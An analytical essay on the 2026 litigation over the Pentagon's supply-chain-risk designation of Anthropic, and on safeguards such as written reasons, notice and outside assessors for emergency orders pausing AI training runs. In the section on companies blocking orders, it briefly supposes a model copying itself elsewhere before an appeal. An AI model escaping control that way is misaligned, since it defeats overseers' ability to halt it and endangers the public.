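The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose.

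According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

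Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump instructed every federal agency in a post to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in San Francisco and Washington, D.C. In San Francisco it asked for a TRO, but Judge Rita Lin treated this as a request for a preliminary injunction so that the government could respond and she could see more evidence. She granted the injunction on 26 March, two days after the hearing.

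Lin thought Anthropic would probably win on several grounds, including that the government had retaliated against its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must show that it would have done the same anyway. The department had worked under the disputed limits for more than a year and had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work. In its own memorandum, it complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin reasoned that if officials were worried only about control of military operations, they could have stopped using Claude.

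She also found that the government had probably violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. The government could not show that the matter was too urgent to hear from Anthropic first, because it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic first saw the memorandum during the lawsuit, and replied that it could not change or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. The government's lawyer knew of no evidence that it could. An official could have resolved this question by telephoning Anthropic before the designation.

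The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) was narrow and left the department free to stop buying Claude. It required Anthropic to post a bond of only $100. Lin delayed its effect for seven days, which gave the government time to appeal.

On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

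In the Washington case, however, which concerned the designation under the other statute, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

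On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim. It thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, and the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

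Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a reasonable point for the government's side, arguing that a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". But the department could protect itself from such a veto by choosing another supplier, which Lin's order allowed.

At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers made a broader argument, saying AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This argument would be dangerous in an emergency law because it is largely true of every large model, so it would justify an order against any company an official distrusted. That is another reason an emergency law should require evidence about a particular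 training run.

The Washington ruling matters more than the California ruling for the 2026 bills, because a company challenging an order under either American bill would have to go to court in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit's decisions are binding. Unless the full court changes the result, the government will cite the ruling whenever it wants judges to defer to a Secretary on AI and national security.

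Anthropic also received no compensation from the judgment it won. It told the Washington court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Lin could declare the measures unlawful and cancel them, but the statute that lets companies challenge agency decisions does not provide for damages.

### What each safeguard would catch

An independent judge is the best protection against an order with little evidence behind it. Judge Lin found the factual mistake about Anthropic's access to its models within weeks. A judge helps less when the court defers heavily to the government, or when the official has a bad motive but a good case. Under the retaliation test, the government can win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the bad motive. That seems right in an emergency, since a model from a company that criticizes the government can be as dangerous as any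 other. The judge should look at the logs on the first night and leave most arguments about motive for the full hearing.

**Written reasons** did not stop the measures against Anthropic. The statute in the California case required a written finding that milder measures were not reasonably available, and Hegseth's letter simply asserted that they were not. The reasons were still useful afterwards because the remark about the press became evidence of retaliation, though a more careful official would have left it out. An AI law should require written reasons before the order takes effect, and require the official to state whether other companies' models have shown the same behaviour. An official who singled out one company would then have to explain why or risk making a false statement.

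The same statute required **notice to the legislature**. Hegseth wrote to the congressional committees, but his letters did not describe any milder measures the department had considered. Notice makes it harder to keep an order secret and lets members see if one company keeps receiving them. It does little to protect a company that the majority in Congress also dislikes, and it would usually come too late to affect a two-day pause. A committee also cannot lift an order by itself.

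The FRONTIER Act's exclusive-means clause would bar officials from bypassing its procedure by using another power against an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause could have applied to the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive against Anthropic, if the directive rested on that kind of risk. But an official could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. The Defense Department called Anthropic an untrustworthy supplier, so the clause would probably not have applied to its action. To close that gap, Congress would have to forbid officials from using purchasing or export powers mainly to stop a company from developing a model.

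Requiring a referral from outside assessors would prevent an official from declaring an emergency that no technical expert could see. It would not help if the official relied on a real but minor fault, or pressured an assessor who needed a government licence to stay in business. It would also block a justified order if the assessor was asleep or had never heard of the run. In the night-time case, the engineer's sworn statement should be enough for the first 72 hours, with an outside assessor's opinion required after that.

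**Penalties for false statements** work best against people outside government. A competitor who invented a story about a dangerous run, or an employee who altered a log out of spite, could go to prison. The penalties don't cover honest mistakes, misleading omissions or most statements of opinion. They are also weak against officials, because the Justice Department would have to prosecute fellow officials. And they wouldn't cover much of what hurt Anthropic. Hegseth's announcement about military contractors was a social media post, and customers had already delayed or cancelled deals by the time the government's lawyer told Lin that the post had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

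If the logs were alarming enough, officials could get an order past all six safeguards and use the pause to gain control of a model. The law should therefore allow only conditions that reduce the danger described in the order. For example, an order could require a company to block a network connection, but not to remove its restrictions on surveillance. With the custody rule from trade-secret law, officials would have much less to gain from prolonging a pause.

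Following these procedures also protects an official who acts honestly. The Commerce Department's June directive reached Anthropic less than four months after the president publicly attacked the company, so many people would have suspected retaliation whatever the department's reasons were. A sworn account of the danger and a judge's signature would have given them better grounds for judging the directive.

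### Companies that try to block a justified order

A company can also ask for a TRO against the government to lift a pause. If a judge grants it by mistake, the model could copy itself elsewhere before anyone appeals, whereas mistakenly keeping the pause for another day costs $6 million in rent. This difference is the strongest argument for the FRONTIER Act's limits on the courts. Large AI companies can afford excellent lawyers, and a judge who cannot read the logs may find a confident company engineer more convincing than a nervous whistleblower.

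Elon Musk's company xAI has used the procedure against two states. Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it, without deciding whether xAI's objections were right. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado’s Impending AI Law Thrown Into More Doubt By Court Ruling* (2026) explains that the state's attorney general had agreed to a pause, as legislators were already considering a rewrite. The pause was to last until 14 days after the court ruled on a preliminary injunction, so it could last far longer than an ordinary TRO.

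In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. It applied for a TRO on 29 July, three days before the ban took effect and nearly three months after the governor had signed it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused the TRO on 31 July because the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. Judge Donovan Frank set a hearing for 19 August, so the ban could apply to xAI for at least 18 days before the hearing.

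These cases give only modest support to the worry that courts will readily block a justified order. xAI got its TRO when the state consented, but not when the state objected. Anthropic waited 17 days for its injunction, plus the seven-day delay. But a company that received a pause order overnight could apply to a court that morning, so no judge could accuse it of waiting too long. The Supreme Court also intervened for the Venezuelan detainees within eight hours, which shows how fast judges can stop the government when they think the harm is irreversible.

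Congress could reduce the danger without barring companies from court, a step that would also protect officials who misuse the power. The pause should stay in force until a judge has heard both sides, with the 72-hour deadline to prevent delay. All challenges should go to the same panel of judges, so that a company cannot look for a friendlier court. The company should have to disclose evidence that hurts its case, as the government must when it applies without notice.

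A bond would help much less. Rule 65(c)'s bond requirement applies to a company that seeks an injunction against the government, but no sum of money would make up for deaths caused by a model that a judge had wrongly released.

If the judge lifts the pause, the ruling should normally take effect 24 hours later, which would give the government time to ask a higher court to keep the run stopped. Lin's ruling was also delayed, by seven days. If the higher court refused, the judge could still bar outside connections when training first resumes, and keep the original checkpoint in custody in case the engineer was right.
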